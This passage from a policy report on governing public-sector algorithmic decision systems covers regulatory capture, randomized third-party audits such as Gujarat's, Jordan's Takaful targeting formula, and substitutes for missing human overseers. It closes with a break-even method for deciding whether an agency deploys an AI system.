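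The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want. A favourable rule may be worth millions to a company but cost each member of the public very little, so the company has far more reason to organise. Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that politicians also want the public's votes, so an industry rarely gets everything it asks for.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later economic research on how regulators work internally, using a model with three levels: a government, a regulator and a company. The regulator learns things about the company that the government does not know. Suppose an inspector discovers that a vendor's software wrongly refuses one applicant in ten. If the inspector reports nothing, the government cannot tell whether the software was fine or the inspector hid the problem, so the vendor can gain by rewarding the inspector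 for staying silent.

A government that runs an AI system may want its problems kept quiet, and it has less need to lobby because it often appoints and pays the regulator. In India, for instance, the central government appoints the members of the Data Protection Board for two-year terms, which it can renew. This doesn't show that members will favour the government, but those who want another term have a reason to avoid offending it.

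The prospect of a job at a company can influence how regulators treat it, even without an explicit deal. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, use a mathematical model to show why a company may prefer this to bribery. Current regulators can see when a company hires a lenient former regulator, so they learn that leniency can lead to a job, whereas bribes are secret. Ordinary anti-corruption measures may not help, because there is no agreement to uncover. Banning former regulators from working for regulated companies for a year or two could reduce the incentive, but it would also make it harder for regulators to recruit scarce AI specialists.

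A regulator may also rely on the regulated company for information. If only the vendor can explain how its model works, the regulator may come to accept the vendor's view of which risks matter. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence. Agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers pay attention to, came up most often, in 15 interviews. The interviews show what experts worry about but do not measure how often companies succeed.

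| Route to capture | Signs an outsider can look for | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Members lose their posts after unwelcome findings, or seats stay empty for long periods | Terms ended on schedule, or few qualified people applied |
| Funding | The budget falls soon after the regulator investigates a ministry | Other agencies had similar cuts |
| Future jobs | Several senior staff have joined companies they regulated | Few other local employers need their skills |
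| Information | Guidance copies a vendor's wording, or every test uses the vendor's data | Inspectors checked the material and found it accurate |

A single sign is rarely enough to show that a regulator has been captured. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that most claims of capture lack rigorous evidence. They use the term only for regulation that consistently or repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public because of the industry's own efforts, and they argue that capture is a matter of degree. According to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop Revolving Door*, critics of job moves between regulators and industry have also relied largely on anecdotes, though better data are becoming available.

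A fairer test is to compare similar cases. An assessor could review a regulator's last 50 decisions to see whether it treated ministries more leniently than private companies for the same breach. A regulator that punishes banks but excuses ministries probably has enough staff to act, so the assessor should look for another reason for the leniency.

### Gujarat: auditors paid by the plants they audited

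Clients can influence auditors in the same ways, especially when the client chooses and pays the auditor. Some of the best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there, run with the state regulator.

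Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

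The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
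- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges back-checked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the back-checks found that 59% did. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings, about 73%, fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

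The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Better auditors do not seem to explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research network that Duflo co-founded. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The effect on air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average effect, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

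The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they helped, but no randomized comparison isolates their effect. Back-checks can strongly deter habitual cheating even when they cover only a fifth of the work. If each visit independently has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

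Honest reports also mattered because the regulator was willing to use them, unlike the health administration in Rajasthan. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once.

In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors to plants at random across the state, so that neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a plant. India's national audit rules of 2025 also require random assignment and bar auditors from having financial links with the projects they audit, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules leave payment to government guidelines and do not address the conflict of interest that payment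 can create. Random assignment makes it harder for a plant to find a lenient auditor, but a plant that still pays the auditor directly could delay the fee or offer something on top of it.

### Applying the same design to AI audits

A law on AI audits could copy all four changes. An independent body would keep a list of qualified auditors, choose one at random for each system, pay them from a fee on deployers, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

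New York City's law on hiring algorithms is closer to Gujarat's old system. It requires an annual bias audit by an independent auditor, but the employer or vendor arranges and pays for it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of covered employers published an audit, and that the published results were within acceptable thresholds. These employers' systems may have been fair, employers with bad results may not have published them, or auditors may have been lenient. It is hard to tell without back-checks. If enough audits become public, an outsider could at least look for results that cluster just inside a legal limit, as the pollution readings did.

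Repeating an AI test is harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again because the vendor may have updated the model. The deployer would have to preserve the version and data that the first auditor used. Two honest auditors could also reach different conclusions if they measured fairness differently. The body that assigns auditors would need to specify some tests in advance, while leaving auditors free to look for other problems.

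Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat's experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, but a small country might have two firms that can audit an AI system, or none. Several countries could share a list if the auditors on it understand the relevant language and records.

Gujarat's regulator wanted better information about other organisations' plants, but a welfare ministry that has just bought an AI system may not want bad news about it. A national audit office or another body outside the ministry's control should therefore choose and pay the auditor.

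### How few audits anyone has published

Many developing countries have no published AI audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments, or roughly 10 to 15 on their strictest definition. They found no full published audit of a system in use in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms.

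The gap between these figures is large enough to suggest that most public algorithms in the regions studied have had no published independent audit. The figures don't give the share of public systems that auditors have examined, because some of the 234 may no longer be in use, other regions have no similar list, and a few of the audits concern commercial face and speech recognition instead of government systems.

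The paper discloses that Eticas, which published the count, also sells audits through its commercial arm, and that Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The count is fairly easy to challenge, because anyone who knows of another published audit can name it. The paper's argument that the shortage is due to a lack of funding rather than skill deserves more caution, since Eticas would benefit if funders required more audits.

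### A completed audit that stayed secret

The count also leaves out unpublished audits, including one that Eticas carried out in 2019 and 2020 in a Latin American country it does not name. The audited system scores 3.9 million children, using 280 pieces of information about them and their families. Each month it alerts local child welfare offices in pilot areas to the 5% of children with the highest estimated risk.

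The model's area under the ROC curve, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.94. If one picks at random a child who later entered the relevant programme and one who did not, the model gives the first child the higher score 94% of the time. This does not mean that 94% of alerts are correct. At the threshold the offices used, the model detected 73% of the cases it was meant to predict.

Such cases are rare, at about 3 per 1,000 children. The table shows what these rates would mean for 100,000 children.

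| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 219 | 81 | 300 |
| Other children | 4,781 | 94,919 | 99,700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Only 4.4% of the alerts concern true cases, and the model misses 81 children. It still does much better than chance, because 5,000 children picked at random would include about 15 true cases. How useful the alerts are depends on whether caseworkers have time to look into 5,000 families carefully, and on what happens to the families who did not need a visit.

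The 0.94 does not depend on how common the cases are, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite right to say that their rarity inflates it. The problem is that it does not measure how many alerts are false or how many children the chosen threshold misses. The audit sensibly recommended showing caseworkers the detection rate instead.

The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, so a "true case" was not necessarily a child in danger. According to the audit, the developers considered five possible targets and chose this one because the model could predict it best. A badly treated child whom the authorities never noticed would not count as a case, so the detection rate for serious harm could be well below 73%.

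The audit also found that the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left them out of the training and testing data. The developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risks than other children.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Eticas described the findings six years later, but confidentiality obligations still prevent it from naming the country. Families there cannot easily use the findings to challenge an alert, and outsiders cannot check whether the ministry fixed anything.

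Other researchers can't check Eticas's work either. This matters because when the government announced the system, Eticas publicly warned that it would act as a poverty detector, and the audit reached the same conclusion. The warning may have been correct, but the finding would be more convincing if another team rechecked it.

The auditors were skilled and had broad access to data, but their client controlled publication. An assessor should therefore read an audit contract before the work starts and check that it sets a publication date, limits the reasons for removing material, and names someone other than the client to decide what to remove.

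### An auditor who could not get in

Amnesty International spent a year designing and attempting an audit of Telangana's Samagra Vedika. No client could have stopped it from publishing the results, but it left the audit incomplete because of "challenges in accessing the underlying system" and a lack of transparency from the developers and the state. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that Amnesty was denied access, though Amnesty's statement does not mention a formal refusal. Posidex, which supplies the matching software, had not answered Amnesty's letter by the time Amnesty published its explanation of the technology.

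An inspector with the power to copy data could test the system's matching, perhaps without the source code. The inspector could take 1,000 random pairs of records that the software had linked and have people check whether both records in each pair belonged to the same person. They could also check a sample of similar records that the software had kept apart, to see how often it missed a true match. Amnesty had no power to demand either sample.

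A government regulator could end up in the same position if the vendor is abroad and the contract gives the state no right to inspect. *Input for the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee Study* (2026), by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warns that decisions can pass from public institutions to foreign companies outside domestic oversight. It recommends that governments buy AI only from vendors whose systems they can audit. A government is best placed to ask for that access before it signs the contract, because the vendor still wants the sale.

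## Choosing substitutes for missing overseers

Filling an empty post or making a regulator independent of its minister can take years, and the widow needs her grant this month. In the meantime, a government can change what happens when nobody acts, add checks that bypass the weak office, rely on outside bodies, or use a second AI system to look for errors. Each option still depends on people, though sometimes on fewer of them or on people who are easier to find.

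### Paying until a person has checked

The simplest protective rule is that an AI system may recommend ending a benefit, but payments continue until a named person has reviewed the case and agreed. If the review is slow, the agency spends more money, but the recipient can still buy food.

In an invented example, a system marks 1,000 recipients a month for removal, 30% of them wrongly, and each receives $50 a month. If payments continue during a two-month review, the agency pays $70,000 to ineligible people for each monthly batch, and 300 entitled families keep $30,000 they would otherwise lose. Many governments would consider that cost reasonable, since losing $100 can mean going hungry.

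The cost rises quickly if there are too few reviewers. An agency that can review only 400 of its 1,000 cases each month will have a backlog of 7,200 after a year and be paying about $252,000 a month to ineligible people. The treasury may respond by hiring reviewers, but it may also abolish the rule or try to recover the money. The rule should therefore let honest recipients keep whatever they received while they waited.

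It also belongs in the payment software, because a written policy may not stop an automatic cut-off. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes a couple in Amman who received Takaful, Jordan's monthly cash grant for poor families. They said their payments stopped for two months, and they believed this was because their son had found a temporary job. Jordan's National Aid Fund, which runs Takaful, disputed this, because its policy lets families keep the grant for a year after a member finds formal work.

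Continued payments can hurt people outside the programme. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, report that until summer 2024 the Fund did not remove families whose circumstances had greatly improved. This protected recipients from some mistaken removals. But more than 400,000 households had applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so families who no longer needed their places were keeping poorer families out.

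The rule doesn't help the widow, who has no payments to continue. She would need a provisional grant that starts if nobody has decided her case within, say, 30 days.

### Letting the system grant but not refuse

An agency can let software approve applications and send the rest to a person. Suppose 100,000 people apply and the system approves 60,000 (these figures are also invented). At 15 minutes each, reading the other 40,000 files is a year's work for seven reviewers. Reading all 100,000 would take 17 reviewers. If 3% of the automatic approvals are wrong, 1,800 ineligible people will receive a total of $90,000 a month. The agency should recheck a random sample of approvals to find out whether that amount is growing.

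Only the people the system did not approve face the delay. If the seven clerks are missing, nobody reads the widow's file, and she is no better off than if the system had refused her. If the clerks are in post, they will know that every file they receive failed the system's test, which may prejudice them against the applicants. The agency can reduce that risk by mixing in some files that the system would have approved.

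This design doesn't work when the number of grants is fixed. The Fund ranked Takaful applicants by poverty and enrolled the poorest until the places ran out, so automatically approving 120,000 households also meant automatically refusing the rest. A government can separate approvals from refusals only if its budget grows with the number of people who qualify.

### Limiting what the system decides, and for how long

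A system needs less supervision if it handles only the kinds of cases it has been tested on. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right for 67.9% of the men but only 39.3% of the women, and it most often underestimated the risk for younger women. The auditors, who had 2,874 records from one hospital, recommended warning staff about this and monitoring or excluding groups with too little data. A programmer can block the scores for such a group in an afternoon, but nurses then have to watch those patients without the system's help.

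Until 2021, Jordan also used a family's ranking to determine how much money it received, which many people found arbitrary and confusing. After complaints, the Fund switched to a simpler rule. According to Janz and Nimeh, a single person receives 40 dinars (about $56) a month, and each further member adds 15 dinars, up to a total of 100. Families can check this amount themselves, so they no longer rely on an official to notice a mistake.

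Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop estimating incomes and pay benefits to everyone in broad groups, such as children and old people. A clerk can check a birth certificate much more easily than a predicted income. The consultancy Development Pathways estimated that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, or just under 1% of national income, and just over 2% by 2035. The Fund's whole budget in 2023 was 240 million dinars. The World Bank, which helps to finance Takaful, argues that targeting is one of the most cost-effective options for governments with little money. If the budget cannot grow, spreading it over more people leaves less for the poorest families.

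Limits on a system's scope tend to weaken over time. According to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program Creating a Brighter Future* (2024), the government approved a plan to use the registry used for Takaful's rankings for five more services, including health insurance and energy support. This could save families from filling in the same form six times, but if the registry contained a mistake, a family could then lose several kinds of help at once.

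A law can also end the system's authority on a fixed date unless a named body publishes a new test and votes to renew that authority. The system then stops if nobody acts, whereas under most safeguards it would keep running. The law should keep existing payments going after that date, but new applicants will have to wait for a person to decide their cases or accept a cruder rule.

Jordan had reason to set such a deadline. Its formula relied on a household survey from 2017 and 2018, when the official poverty rate was 15.7%. By early 2022 the rate was 24.1%, yet officials were still revising the formula in summer 2024. Renewal can become routine, which is the usual weakness of an end date. The US Congress, for example, has renewed the Section 702 surveillance programme several times since 2008.

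### Three trials of outside checks

The case for these designs rests mainly on arithmetic and examples like Jordan's. The evidence for outside checks is stronger, but it comes from ordinary government spending rather than AI.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits on Indonesian village road projects. The trial covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Engineers independently estimated the price and quantity of everything that went into each road, and Olken compared their totals with the villages' official accounts to measure missing spending. Some villages learned that their chance of a government audit had risen from the usual 4% to 100%. The share of spending missing fell by eight percentage points.

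Olken also tried involving more villagers in monitoring, but this had little effect on average. It worked only where local elites had limited control of the process and villagers had little reason to leave the work to others. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Missing wages are easier to notice because they come out of a particular labourer's pay, while the loss from missing gravel is shared by everyone.

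The second trial used phone calls to monitor a programme that Telangana began in 2018, which paid nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers. Officials in randomly chosen areas learned that callers would phone farmers to measure how well the programme was working. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, found that this reduced the number of farmers who did not receive their money by 7.8%. If 20 in every 100 farmers would otherwise have missed out (an invented figure), the calls would have cut that to about 18. The gain was small, but the World Bank's *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery using Phone-Based Monitoring Impact Evaluation 2018* (2025) puts the cost at only 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered.

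Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery from 2003 to 2015 and audited how they had spent federal money. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020) reports a sample of 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Because the lottery picked some places more than once, researchers could compare municipalities that had already been audited with those facing their first audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. In the paper's model, most of the reduction comes from officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election.

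The fall of eight percentage points in Indonesia is much larger than the fall of 8% in Brazil. If a quarter of the money were going missing, the first would leave 17% missing and the second 23%.

### What carries over to AI decisions

Olken's engineers measured the road instead of reading the accounts. The equivalent for an AI system is to visit a sample of applicants and decide their cases from scratch, as the proposed recheck of South African refusals would do. Telangana's phone calls would also be easy to adapt, as long as the callers also phone people the system refused. Recipients can say whether the money arrived, but refused applicants may not know whether they qualified, so the caller has to ask about their income and apply the rules. Calls also miss people without phones, who make up 21% of Jordan's population according to Human Rights Watch's report.

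The deterrent effect is less likely to transfer. An official who expects an audit can steal less gravel, but a regression that overestimates poor families' incomes will make the same mistakes whether or not anyone announces an audit. The threat of an audit can influence only people, for instance by prompting a manager to fix the formula or a clerk to open the file. It will have no effect on a clerk who lacks the authority to change the result.

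The legal consequences also differ. Stealing federal money is a crime, while approving a poor formula usually isn't, so AI audits may deter nobody unless the law imposes consequences for a bad result. For example, it could suspend the system's power to refuse people until the agency corrects the fault.

The chance of an audit matters too. If the two engineers in the earlier example chose systems by lottery, each public AI system would have a 12% chance of inspection each year, much closer to Indonesia's original 4% than to certainty. A government could guarantee a quick test of every system that can refuse a benefit or send police to someone's door, and use the lottery only for full inspections.

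Indonesia's experience with public participation in checking wages and materials suggests that applicants will check their own grants if they can see the reasons. Few will take the time to examine the formula's weights, so that has to be someone's job.

### Funders that set conditions

Development banks and foundations pay for many of the AI systems used in poorer countries, so they could require evaluations where no regulator does. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development is between $350 million and $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. They know of no funder that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding. The World Bank's environmental and social rules, which borrowers must follow, do not mention AI.

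Their proposed contract would require an independent evaluation, funded in the project budget, that measures what happens to people as well as how the model performs. It would also guarantee, before anyone knows the findings, that they will be published. This guarantee matters because the child welfare audit stayed secret even though a funder had prompted it.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite some encouraging evidence from medicine. In a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting positive results fell from 57% to 8% after researchers had to register their trials in advance. Registration makes it harder to hide a disappointing result, though other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall.

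### Testing funder oversight on Takaful

Jordan is a hard test of this idea because the World Bank had money and technical influence there. It helped develop Takaful's formula and supported a pandemic cash project worth $1.014 billion, more than 99% of which went directly to recipients.

Takaful's formula is a proxy means test, like Kenya's. The Fund uses its prediction or the income the household reported, whichever is higher, and divides it by the number of members. Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews and found several problems with the process:

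- Ten applicants said they had raised their stated income or lowered their expenses because the online form rejected the real figures. A higher stated income could then have pushed them down the ranking.
- The Fund counts only a household's Jordanian members. Most Jordanian women cannot pass their citizenship to their children, so it treats many mothers with foreign husbands as living alone.
- In a 2020 survey of applicants, 75% did not know that they could complain about the registration process.

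The Fund replied that it accepts expenses up to about 20% above income, and that it set this limit because many applicants had reported high expenses and no income. Such reports are a fair reason to ask questions, but families also cover such gaps with loans and help from relatives. The Fund confirmed the rule about Jordanian members.

The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees working on Takaful. Human Rights Watch calculates that each employee would have had to handle 934 appeals, even if all of them had worked only on appeals. That is about five per working day, so the ratio alone does not prove that a fair review was impossible. But the employees also had to run the programme. If a fifth of them handled appeals (an invented share), each would have had about 20 minutes per case. The Fund said it had responded to 98% of grievances, but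 we cannot tell from this figure how many decisions it corrected.

The World Bank defended Takaful as "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective" poverty programmes in Jordan. The Bank said it was helping to refine the formula and expected to disclose the results of an evaluation in July 2023. The Fund refused to publish the indicators and weights, which it called "constantly changing".

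The pandemic project included an independent check, but it could not have found these problems. The National Aid Fund's *Terms of Reference Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Project* asked an outside firm to verify payments and phone a sample of recipients. It defined eligible households as those the Fund had assessed as eligible under its own criteria, and it did not ask the firm to contact anyone the Fund had refused. The firm had to deliver its reports to the planning ministry and sign a non-disclosure agreement if the client wanted one. The check was a sensible way to find out whether money had been misdirected, but its sample could not include families that never got onto the list of recipients.

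### What the published formula revealed

Janz and Nimeh made the weights public in December 2025, in a study carried out with the Fund's cooperation. The weights support part of what villagers had told Human Rights Watch about old cars they used to fetch water. If the weights predict the logarithm of income, as in Kenya's formula, owning one ten-year-old car raises a household's predicted income by about 55%.

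The weights also conflict with the Fund's statement to Human Rights Watch that a household headed by a woman would be more likely to qualify than an otherwise identical one headed by a man. In the published formula, a female head raises predicted income by 2% to 13%, depending on her marital status, which makes the household less likely to qualify. The Fund may have been describing another version, since it spoke of 57 indicators and the published table contains 44 weights. But outsiders could not have noticed the discrepancy and asked about it while the weights were secret.

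Janz and Nimeh recommend that the Fund stop using whichever income is higher and use only the formula's prediction, partly to reduce errors from reported incomes. Their recommendation supports one of Human Rights Watch's main criticisms. Both researchers had access to the Fund's data, and one also has a post at the World Bank. They also found that the Fund had to correct errors in its income records during 2022. The grant itself seems to have helped, since children in families that received it were more likely to be in school, but data problems make the size of the effect uncertain.

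The Bank is still investing in Jordan, through a new $400 million programme. A modernised social registry should cover 75% of the population, according to a World Bank fact sheet (2025). By January 2026 the Bank had paid out $111 million and rated progress as satisfactory, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* (2026). The registry was running about six months late, and the complaints mechanism was in transition.

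The Takaful case suggests two reasons why funders make imperfect overseers. A bank that helped design a formula has a reputation to protect when it evaluates that formula. It also can't easily threaten to stop the money, because poor families would suffer first. The bank could more credibly threaten to withhold payments for software and consultants until an evaluator chosen by neither the bank nor the agency had rechecked a sample of refusals and published the result.

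### Ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners

Other outsiders, such as ombudsmen, have less money but more freedom. An ombudsman can usually demand an answer without going to court. In Kenya, the Ombudsman made the health authority reply to reporters, but the authority's reply left out the formula's weights. An ombudsman is therefore more useful when an agency ignores people than when it gives inadequate answers.

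Journalists and campaigners can investigate an agency that has captured its official overseers. ICAAD, a human rights group, points out that lawyers, reporters and affected parents exposed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. In the United States, reporters read the audit logs of Flock, a company whose cameras record number plates. They found that local police had run searches on behalf of federal immigration authorities, including more than 4,000 traced through one Illinois department's records. At least 53 cities have since cancelled their contracts with Flock.

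ICAAD is seeking funds for this kind of work, and its examples are all successes, which leaves out an unknown number of faulty systems that no reporter investigated. Success can also come slowly, as with Robodebt, which ran for more than four years. Outsiders also need access to records, such as Flock's logs, and they can't order an agency to repay anyone. A funder could help by paying for several years of routine checks instead of one investigation after a scandal.

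### Using AI to check decisions

A second AI system can read far more files than a clerk. It might find the bill of sale for the motorcycle in the widow's application, where the first system checked only the vehicle register. It could also sort appeals by cause, so one official could handle hundreds of complaints about the same register together.

How much this helps depends on who receives the results. In a hypothetical example, an agency refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. A second system flags 80% of the wrongful refusals and 10% of the correct ones, producing 1,350 flags.

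| Staff time available | Errors corrected without the second system | Errors corrected with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 300 cases | 15 | 89 |
| 1,350 cases | 68 | 400 |

The calculation assumes that staff choose cases at random when they have no flags, and that they recognise every error they see. If they have time for 300 cases, the second system makes them about six times as effective. Without staff, nobody reads the list it produces. Galdon Clavell and Magaard make the same point about a landslide warning system, which is useful only if somebody can take the warning to the village and help people leave.

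Staff also have to act on good warnings, and Penda Health's clinicians often did not. The second system, like a human reviewer, needs evidence that the first system lacked. The agency should test the second system with planted errors. Applicants may learn to write text that manipulates it, so it should not be able to approve payments permanently.

Linking flags to a protective rule can make them useful before anybody reads them. If each flag automatically started a provisional grant of $50 a month, 400 wrongly refused people would receive a total of $20,000 a month while they waited, and 950 ineligible people would receive $47,500. The second system could then delay harm but not cause a refusal. Somebody would still have to decide the cases eventually, or the cost would keep growing.

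### Matching the substitute to the problem

The table compares the substitutes for each kind of missing overseer. Its entries are judgments about how each substitute works, since the trials tested only audits and phone calls. Requiring a person's agreement before a benefit ends can help a powerless reviewer by giving them a veto. It does little to stop a captured reviewer, who can sign every removal on the day it arrives.

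| Substitute | Not in post | Overloaded | Powerless | Captured | Who must still act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay until a person has checked | For a while | Yes | Yes | No | A reviewer, and a treasury that accepts the cost |
| Grant but not refuse | Only with a deadline | Yes | Partly | No | A reviewer for everyone else |
| Limit the scope | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Someone who can stop the agency widening it |
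| End authority on a fixed date | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | A legislature willing to let it lapse |
| Random outside audits | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | A court or ministry that punishes bad results |
| Phone calls to applicants | No | No | No | Partly | Managers who respond to what callers learn |
| Funder conditions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, unless the funder built the system | An independent evaluator, and a funder willing to withhold money |
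| Ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | An agency or court that responds to exposure |
| AI that checks decisions | No | Yes | No | No | Staff who read the flags and can change the result |

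## Deciding whether to deploy

An agency often has to decide whether to use an AI system before anyone knows whether the people meant to oversee it will do so. It can deploy the system, deploy a narrower version, wait, or refuse. It has to compare the system with the current way of deciding cases. A system with many faults may still be better than a very bad office, and an accurate system may leave more people without help than the clerks it replaces.

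### Comparing the system with the process it replaces

In an invented example, a million people claim a benefit each year. The current process wrongly refuses 8% of them and corrects a quarter of those errors, which leaves 60,000 people wrongly without the benefit. The agency is considering an AI system and promises that appeals will correct half of the system's errors, but in a pilot they corrected 2%.

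| | Wrongly refused | Corrected | Left without the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | 80,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| System that wrongly refuses 5% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 49,000 |
| System that wrongly refuses 7% | 70,000 | 1,400 | 68,600 |
| The same 7% system, if the promise came true | 70,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |

The 7% system makes fewer mistakes than the clerks but leaves 8,600 more people without the benefit, because so few of its mistakes are ever put right. The highest error rate at which a new system still breaks even is:

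old error rate × (1 − old share corrected) ÷ (1 − new share corrected)

Here that is 8% × 0.75 ÷ 0.98, or about 6.1%. If the agency used the promised 50% instead, the limit would be 12%, and it could approve a system that makes one and a half times as many errors as its clerks. It should therefore count only corrections that somebody has observed, such as planted errors that reviewers caught or money paid to people who won their appeals. If there has been no pilot, the agency should enter zero, which lowers the limit only to 6.0%.

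To measure the error rates, the agency can run the system in the background for a few months while clerks keep deciding claims. Independent staff then recheck a random sample of the same claims. If they check 1,000 claims and find that the system wrongly refused 5%, the true rate could be as high as about 6.5%, which is over the limit. Checking 2,000 would lower that upper bound to about 6.0%. The old process's 60,000 is also an estimate, so a small advantage for the system may not be real. The same sample will show how many ineligible people each process pays. The agency should report that separately, because money saved by refusing ineligible people doesn't help eligible people who are wrongly refused.

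Another alternative to the AI system, as Green points out, is to reform the present process. Suppose the system's budget would instead pay for enough appeals officers to correct half of the clerks' errors. The reformed process would then leave 40,000 people without the benefit, and the AI system would have to wrongly refuse fewer than about 4.1% of claimants to do better.

### What the sum leaves out

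The sum gives all errors equal weight. Suppose the old process's 60,000 uncorrected errors are spread evenly, so that 12,000 fall on the poorest 200,000 claimants. The 5% system leaves 49,000 uncorrected errors, but if 30,000 of those fall on the same 200,000 people, their risk of an uncorrected error rises from 6% to 15%. An official could reasonably reject the system for that reason alone.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do and how long they last. Counting the months that people go without a benefit is often fairer than counting the people. If the clerks' errors last six months on average and the system's last a year, claimants lose 360,000 months of payments to the clerks' 60,000 errors and 588,000 months to the system's 49,000. Some harms shouldn't be added together. For example, a city can't make up for wrongful arrests by processing parking permits more accurately.

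A system may also wrongly refuse the same people again and again. Suppose clerks and a system each wrongly refuse 5% of a million people, and everybody applies again the next year. If the clerks' errors are independent, they will wrongly refuse about 2,500 people both times. A system that relies on the same outdated register will refuse all 50,000 twice. Real clerks fall somewhere in between, because a prejudiced clerk repeats errors too. But correcting the system's register could help all 50,000 at once, if somebody notices the pattern.

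Finally, the agency has to ask whether it could return to the old process. If it dismisses the clerks and stops printing the forms, it can't easily switch off a system that turns out badly. When it compares the new system with the old process, the agency should include the cost of keeping some of the old staff for the first year.

### Choosing between the four decisions

Green would first identify "red lines", which are uses that a government should ban however accurate the system is, and includes police facial recognition among them. The sum can't settle such cases, because a more accurate system for tracking protesters may do more damage than a less accurate one.

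For other uses, Green asks how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task and is open to inspection, and the standard is higher when an error would do more harm. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can have the main role. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm should have a role only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

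This way of sorting cases is sensible when people could do the work instead, but a clinic with no radiologist can't choose to have people read its X-rays. The table below therefore adds the state of the overseers to the comparison with the old process.

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Independent tests put the system clearly below the break-even rate, including for the groups most at risk, and somebody outside the agency can stop it |
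| Deploy in a narrower form | The system does well on some kinds of case, or its approvals are reliable but nobody has shown that its wrongful refusals get corrected |
| Wait | One specific thing is missing, such as a test or a team of reviewers, and somebody has the money and a date for supplying it |
| Refuse | The use crosses a red line, the system does worse than an affordable alternative, or its errors are severe and nobody could stop it |

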